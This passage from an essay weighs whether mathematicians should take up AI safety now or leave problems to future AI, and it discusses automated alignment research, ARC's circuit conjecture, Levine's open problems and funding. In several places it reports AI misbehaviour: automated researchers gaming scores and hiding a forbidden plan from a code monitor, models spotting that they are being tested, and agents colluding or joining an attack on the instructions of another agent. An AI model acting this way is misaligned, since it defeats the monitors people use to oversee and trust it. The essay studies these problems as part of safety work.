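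The experiment also provides some evidence about the two models of research. The automated researchers did about as well in 30 further runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Guidance from an experienced researcher seems to add little for faults that good tests already measure.

But earlier human research was useful. On sycophancy, 98% of the automated methods built on one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the share of the gap that the automated researchers closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. So people who had studied sycophancy years earlier seem to have helped the AI more than people who offered it ideas at the start of a run.

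Deferral depends on one AI system being able to align a more capable one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet optimized for the same kind of simulated conversations used to measure its success. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

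A monitor found the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed its code. The researchers often gave themselves away by writing down what they were doing, so a system that concealed its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

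The first version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title adds "well-characterized", which is an important restriction because an automated researcher can't improve its score on a fault that nobody has noticed or learned to measure.

### Errors that look like good research

A harder task is deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a new system is safe to release. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI could get this judgment badly wrong even without trying to deceive anyone. No benchmark gives the right answer, experts disagree, and researchers can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does.

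If people train AIs to do research by rewarding work that looks right, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example, an AI doing research tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Even correct results can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers run ten studies to look for hidden aims in an AI system, and each study has a 50% chance of missing them. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss them is about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and makes every study useless, the chance rises to about 10%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share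 assumptions.

Other sciences have usually recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". They dropped the idea because of later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. The mistake did little harm in the meantime, but a mistaken AI safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected the error.

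Banning AI from alignment research wouldn't be enough, because people make these errors too. The argument is a reason to work now on how to check research done by AI. We can't leave this question to a later AI, because we would need the answer before we could trust the AI's work on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research projects that people have finished but that the AI hasn't seen, so that experts can compare its judgement with the known outcome.

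Mathematical questions are much safer to defer in this respect, because a computer can check a formal proof even if nobody trusts the AI that wrote it.

Even an AI that can be trusted to do safety research will help only if someone assigns it that research. AI companies say they will redirect AI labour to safety when the risks become serious, but none has committed to redirecting a particular share of it, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*.

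### How long the wait might be

Forecasts of when AI will be able to take over this work vary widely. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or speed up sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in mid-2030. By July 2026, the site's forecast was October 2032. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should be confident about the date. His own 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

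This uncertainty affects which work is worth doing. Suppose 100 people are studying a question that governments must settle in six years, and research capacity will at some point grow a hundredfold. If it grows after five years, the field will have done the equivalent of 10,500 person-years of work by the deadline, and one more person-year adds about 0.01%. If it grows after 15 years, the field will have done 600 person-years by the deadline, and one more adds about 0.17%.

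If the two dates are equally likely, about 95% of the extra year's expected contribution comes from the case where AI arrives too late to help. So a researcher who chooses this question should plan her work for that case and avoid projects that make sense only if AI finishes them for her.

Many questions about AI have no fixed deadline, though. If AI improves faster, people will have to know how to control a superintelligence sooner, but they will probably also get AI's help sooner. For these questions, what matters is the time between the arrival of AI that can help and the arrival of dangerous AI. Someone who expects both in 2029 could be as worried about that interval as someone who expects both in 2045.

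A longer wait for advanced AI would still change what is worth doing now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a case in which AI doesn't take over AI research until 2045. The safety community would then have about 20 more years to understand the transition and build resources, and AI progress would probably accelerate more slowly after the takeover of research. Ord's argument for training and recruiting people first would apply again, though a donor might struggle to find good uses for money in a more crowded field.

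### A test for any question

The same test applies to scientific and strategic questions: whether the answer loses value if it comes late, whether later work depends on it, and whether people can trust whoever would research the question later.

| Question | Does a late answer lose value? | Does later work need it? | Can people trust a later AI's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this conjecture about prime numbers true? | Very little | Sometimes, for other theorems | Yes, if a computer can check the proof |
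| Which vaccine would prevent a disease that is killing people now? | Yes | Yes, for data from trials | Largely, once trials confirm it |
| How can developers reduce a fault that good tests already measure? | Yes, if people are already using the model | Yes, as a starting point for AI | Only as far as the tests go |
| How can people tell when an AI's safety assessment is wrong? | Yes | Yes, for any research that people hand over to AI | No |
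| How should countries divide up distant galaxies? | No, unless an early treaty settles it | Very little | It depends on who controls the AI |

A question can wait if answering it late would do little harm, nothing else depends on it, and people will be able to check the answer. If any of these conditions isn't met, someone has a reason to start now. Whether a particular researcher should do so also depends on whether she sees a way to make progress on the question and how many others are already working on it.

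The test works only for fairly narrow questions. "How do we align AI?" is too broad, because only some parts of it can wait. The mathematician might leave it to AI to find a better way of training models not to flatter their users, but still spend the next three years working out how to tell whether ten reassuring studies all depend on the same mistake.

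## How do researchers and funders combine the two in practice?

A mathematician can work on the transition and on open problems at the same time by choosing a problem whose answer people will need to build AI safely. MIRI wrote a list of such problems in 2014, and other researchers have since written new lists. Some of the problems are stated precisely enough for an outsider to see what would count as a solution, though most are still far removed from the AI systems that companies sell.

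### A circuit that avoids zeros

Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, though nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, turns this idea into an exact conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

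The conjecture is about circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple operations that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. In a reversible circuit, you can always work back from the output to the input. A reversible circuit that acts on strings of 30 digits has about a million possible inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit mixes up its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

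Some circuits have this unlikely property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every digit, an input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, and that a computer can check it. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a hint. For every circuit with the property, some fairly short hint makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no hint does. "Fast" and "fairly short" mean that the running time and hint length grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

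ARC took several attempts to find this wording. An early version was about circuits that always output a single 1, but a checking program could pass that test by running the circuit on a few random inputs and ignoring the hint. The 99% figure also matters, because with 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a claim in the theory of computing that most specialists think is false.

A proof that no such program exists would refute the conjecture, but it may be impossible to prove the conjecture true. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics are too weak to do so, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Researchers might still find a program they have good reason to trust, and for ARC's purposes that would be a success even without a proof.

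The conjecture still seems to be open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under a further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, but had not worked on it directly for some time when it published *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

ARC cares about circuits because a trained neural network is also a computation that does something very unlikely. Anyone can test the model GPT-5.6 on randomly generated mathematics problems and find that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing the arithmetic inside it. ARC wants explanations that would make such predictions possible. If researchers knew why a model gives truthful answers during training, they might be able to predict when it would stop, for instance because it does so only when it detects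 signs that it is in training. The explanations are meant for computers, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand them, so Thurston probably wouldn't have counted them as progress.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the center's executive director, describes the center's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The conjecture is a formal version of this bet, and ARC says it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. The second bet is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to behave that way. The director thinks this is less likely than not.

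The director sees about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. Counting smaller benefits too, ARC's work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. If a takeover would kill everyone, that 0.4 percentage point reduction is 40 times the break-even figure for the medical researcher in the earlier example. ARC could then employ up to 40 people of her ability and still do more good than they would in medicine. But the estimate of ARC's effect on the risk is the director's guess, made in a post that also advertises jobs at ARC.

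The same post contains a good argument against working at ARC. Its author thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing safety methods could in principle keep working until AI is broadly superhuman. If so, the main danger is that developers will apply those methods badly, and a new theory would help much less than more careful work inside companies. One advantage of ARC's plan is that, if it fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, whereas few people who work on famous conjectures could expect to find out so soon.

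### Coins and cooperating programs

The Sydney institute said that many mathematicians lacked a clear way into AI safety. Levine (2026) tries to provide one in *Math for AI safety*, which lists eight open problems sorted by branch of mathematics. He says that a working mathematician can start on them without any experience in AI safety.

In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned to move right instead of going to the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two.

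Levine's problem reduces the game to a single line. A small neural network learns to imitate perfect play, and in a fraction ε of the training games the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end. The task is to find the probability that the trained network moves right when the coin is to its left. The answer should be a formula in terms of ε, the network's size and how the game presents positions to it. The randomness comes from the network's initial weights.

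Mathematicians know the answer for the simplest kind of player, whose decisions are a linear function of its input. For that player, the starting numbers make no difference, and only the way the game presents positions matters. They also know the answer for infinitely large networks, under some assumptions. For ordinary networks, the problem was still open in September 2026, even with only two artificial neurons and even when the coin never moves in training.

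A formula for two neurons would be a first case of predicting which of two goals a network will learn. At present, researchers train the network and find out afterwards. They could infer very little from the formula about a chatbot with trillions of adjustable numbers. But if it showed that a few unusual training games are enough to teach the right goal, engineers could test whether the same holds for larger systems.

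Another of Levine's problems builds on MIRI's theorem about programs that read each other's code. FairBot, the program in that theorem, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each copy would find it and cooperate, so the claim would be true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication can also prove that both copies cooperate. The same theorem had made it hard for MIRI to design an AI that could trust its successor.

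This version of FairBot may search forever, which no real program can do. The mathematician Andrew Critch therefore studied copies that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that they cooperate once the limit is large enough. Levine asks how large the limit must be, and a solution would be an explicit number of symbols for a particular proof system. If the number is a few thousand, real agents could use the method, but if it is larger than the number of atoms in the universe, we can learn little about them from the theorem.

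Levine also sees a danger that agents able to read each other's code could cooperate against the people they work for, in ways people can't detect. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Levine notes that they got this goal from another agent, not a person. They didn't need Löb's theorem to do it, so a theory of perfectly logical programs covers only a small part of the problem.

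### Problems that an AI wrote overnight

One night in July 2026, while Levine slept, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of these problems. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. Those that passed became the starting list for a public collection. During this check, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected his theorem that month, and other researchers have since proved a version of it in Lean.

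If AI can write such problems and find mistakes in the published literature, it may soon solve the problems too. A computer can check a proof about FairBot whether a person or an AI finds it, so by the test in the previous section, researchers can leave that problem for later unless other work depends on it. The mathematician would probably contribute more by judging which answers matter for real systems. An AI also did part of this judging in Levine's project, although he chose the overall structure and several colleagues commented on a draft.

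An exact problem can also distract people from the reason they chose it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about AI and mathematics, quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He, who argues that many unsolved problems in AI safety are substantively mathematical and observes that mathematicians cope with heavy things by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". The coin problem could easily become one. A researcher could guard against this by deciding in advance what she would test on a larger network if she found the formula.

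### Lean as a tool for software

Mathematicians use Lean to check proofs, and programmers can use it too. Someone testing a function that adds two 64-bit numbers can't try every pair of inputs, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ of them, but a formal proof can show that the function is right for all of them. Engineers could also prove that a program never gives a user access to somebody else's files.

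According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*, the non-profit that develops Lean began in July 2023 with a five-year mission that covers mathematics, software and hardware. It set out to handle proofs of a million lines, and the first Riemann proof was 17 times that length. Its supporters include the Sloan Foundation and a branch of the Simons Foundation. Donors could sensibly fund it for the sake of mathematics alone or secure computers alone.

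Software verified with Lean could protect power grids and hospitals from attack, and make it harder for an AI agent to break out of the computer system it runs on. That would help even if alignment remained unsolved. But Lean can't show that an AI system is safe, because nobody knows how to state "this model won't deceive its users" as a property of a neural network. Work on Lean may also speed up AI, since companies can use automatic proof checking to train better models.

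### Two medallists with different forecasts

Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI's safety team on 23 July 2026, at a press conference for that year's prizewinners. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to use the publicity to direct people into AI safety. He was also "quite confident" that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do.

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, expects AI to help mathematicians, not replace them. He thinks people will supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. As AI improves, mathematicians will count more of their work as technical detail and leave it to AI, much as they now leave long calculations to computers. Tsimerman doubts that AI will remain unable to develop theory. He pointed out that people had said AI would never do mathematics,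 and then that it would do competition problems but never research.

If Tsimerman is right, a mathematician who leaves the field loses a few years of work that AI would soon have overtaken, but if Deng is right, she may lose a whole career of ideas that AI would have helped her develop. The Riemann proof fits Deng's description well, since the main idea was Alpöge's, but it could also be a stage on the way to the future that Tsimerman expects. Deng's forecast is about mathematics and isn't an argument that safety matters less.

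In early August Tsimerman helped organise a meeting of about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's offices. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that they discussed several futures for their subject. It might become more like software engineering, with hundreds of people working on one problem, or like running a museum, with people selecting from what AI discovers. Another suggestion was that mathematicians move into AI safety. Tsimerman said there was no consensus about what mathematicians want.

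AI companies also recruit mathematicians for other jobs, and the mathematician who started the LessWrong discussion was worried about colleagues who take them without thinking about the risks. Someone who takes such a job stops working on open problems and safety, unless the job involves one of them. So mathematics departments and safety groups compete for people with each other and with the rest of the AI industry, which can usually pay more.

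### What it costs to change fields

Mathematicians' skills are worth less to AI safety if they don't transfer. The French mathematician Stéphane Mallat is optimistic that they do. He told AFP, in a report Vanguard carried, that farm workers who lost their jobs to tractors had to retrain and move to cities, but that people who know mathematics can do an enormous number of things.

Research on scientists who change direction is less encouraging. *The pivot penalty in research*, which Ryan Hill, Benjamin Jones and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, covers millions of scientific papers and patents. Hill and colleagues measured how far a scientist had moved by comparing the journals she cited in a new paper with those she had cited before. The further she had moved, the less impact her new work tended to have. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.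 It also affected scientists who turned to Covid-19 during the pandemic, when they had an urgent reason to change direction.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI safety. Scientists who change fields may differ from those who stay, although the pandemic makes that less likely to explain the whole effect. Hill and colleagues also compared papers by how much attention they received, and a modest paper on an urgent problem can be worth more than a widely cited one on something else. Still, the average newcomer to AI safety will probably be less productive at first than in her old field.

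In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, sometimes sets aside grants for a particular topic. Myers examined which scientists applied for these grants and how close their earlier work was to the topic. He found that a funder has to offer a substantial amount to persuade a scientist to change direction even slightly. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

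These results suggest that funders should look for safety problems close to what people already do. A logician who works on FairBot hardly has to change fields, and an analyst could start on the coin problem with mathematics she knows. Someone who leaves number theory to negotiate treaties makes a much bigger change. But the most convenient problem isn't always the most useful one. If the greatest need is for people who can judge whether a company's safety evidence is sound, some mathematicians will do more good by switching to that work, even if they make slow progress for a few years.

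A short trial can reduce the risk of changing fields. Levine lists a month-long course in AI safety theory for mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, as well as programmes that pair newcomers with a mentor for a first project. A mathematician can use one of these to find out whether she is good at the work before she resigns from her department.

### Projects that serve both aims

Some funders and policy groups support work on both scientific problems and a good transition. *The Launch Sequence*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, collects concrete projects, some of which would speed up science and others strengthen security. In the foreword, IFP argues that the order in which people develop technologies can matter as much as which ones they develop. For example, an AI that finds security holes is much less dangerous if defenders have already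 used a similar system to fix them.

IFP, too, thinks somebody has to direct AI to the most important problems, since companies have little reason to test medicines they can't patent or to repeat other people's experiments. The foreword cites the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen, who lists medical technologies that people know how to develop, such as better vaccines against malaria and tuberculosis. Together they would save about 3.6 million lives a year, but most likely none will be ready within five years.

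To someone who counts only people alive today, getting all of these technologies a year sooner would be worth as much as cutting extinction risk by about 0.045 percentage points. Most safety projects would struggle to reduce the risk that much, but ARC estimates its own effect at about nine times that. Neither figure measures what an extra million dollars would achieve.

Some projects help with both aims, so they don't require this comparison. A method for quickly adapting vaccines to new viruses would save lives in an ordinary epidemic and also help if somebody used AI to design a virus. IFP warns that people might roll out such defences more slowly than a virus can spread, so it also wants companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and check who their customers are.

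IFP sometimes advises waiting. When it wrote the foreword, proving the security of all the software in critical infrastructure would have been extremely expensive, but AI might suddenly make it affordable. IFP thought starting too early would be wasteful, and recommended tracking how fast AI was improving and speeding up how governments buy software, so that they could act quickly when the price fell. The Riemann proof suggests that the time may be close, though a proof about primes isn't the same task as verifying a power station's control system.

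IFP put spending on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year. *Science: A New Golden Age*, a White House report (Kratsios, 2026), puts the US government's annual research budget at about $200 billion. The government could therefore double spending on AI safety with about 0.05% of that budget, leaving nearly all of it for other research. The $100 million figure is rough and probably out of date, but even ten times as much would be only 0.5%. A private donor with a fixed amount to give does have to choose, and so does a safety group that can find money but not experienced researchers.

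### Who pays for mathematics now

Some of the new money for mathematics comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, through the Simons Foundation's $15 million programme. The programme will pay for workshops and set standards for using AI in mathematics. This is work on both open problems and the transition, since it helps one profession adapt to AI before most others have to. But it doesn't make AI systems safer, and it gives the two companies a financial role in deciding how mathematicians judge their products.

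Larger sums go towards making AI better at mathematics. Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors, and the trading firm XTX Markets added $13.5 million to their AI for Math Fund (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2025). The fund now totals $31.5 million, more than twice as much as the Simons programme. If funders keep spending more on producing proofs than on explaining them, mathematicians may get more proofs than they can absorb.

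The White House report could affect mathematics much more than either fund. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants the government to support individual scientists ahead of what he calls "legacy institutions". He recommends longer grants for the best researchers, faster decisions, prizes, and "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer back an unusual proposal. He also wants to create temporary teams to remove particular obstacles, much like the group that develops Lean, and to prepare research institutions for AI, because institutions built for the last century will hold back even the best models.

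*White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the White House plan as a shift of money away from elite universities. A budget memo attached to the report already gives government agencies specific instructions for carrying out the recommendations, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

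Critics think the plan would do great damage. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy expert at the University of Michigan, says in Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report* that the administration wants to destroy universities and has no respect for basic research, which industry won't fund. Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, two scholars at the mathematicians' congress, also worried about the report, which uses AI in mathematics as a case study. They saw it as an example of how people might use AI's success to justify cutting support for mathematicians.

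Funding that mathematicians lose this way may go to other scientists or to new organisations working on other problems, but it won't go to AI safety. Kratsios's proposals could help both AI safety and work on open scientific problems. A long grant to an individual would let a number theorist spend two years finding out whether she can contribute to alignment, without first persuading a committee of number theorists that she should. But if universities lose the money that supports their mathematics departments, they will train fewer mathematicians, and AI safety organisations will have fewer to recruit.
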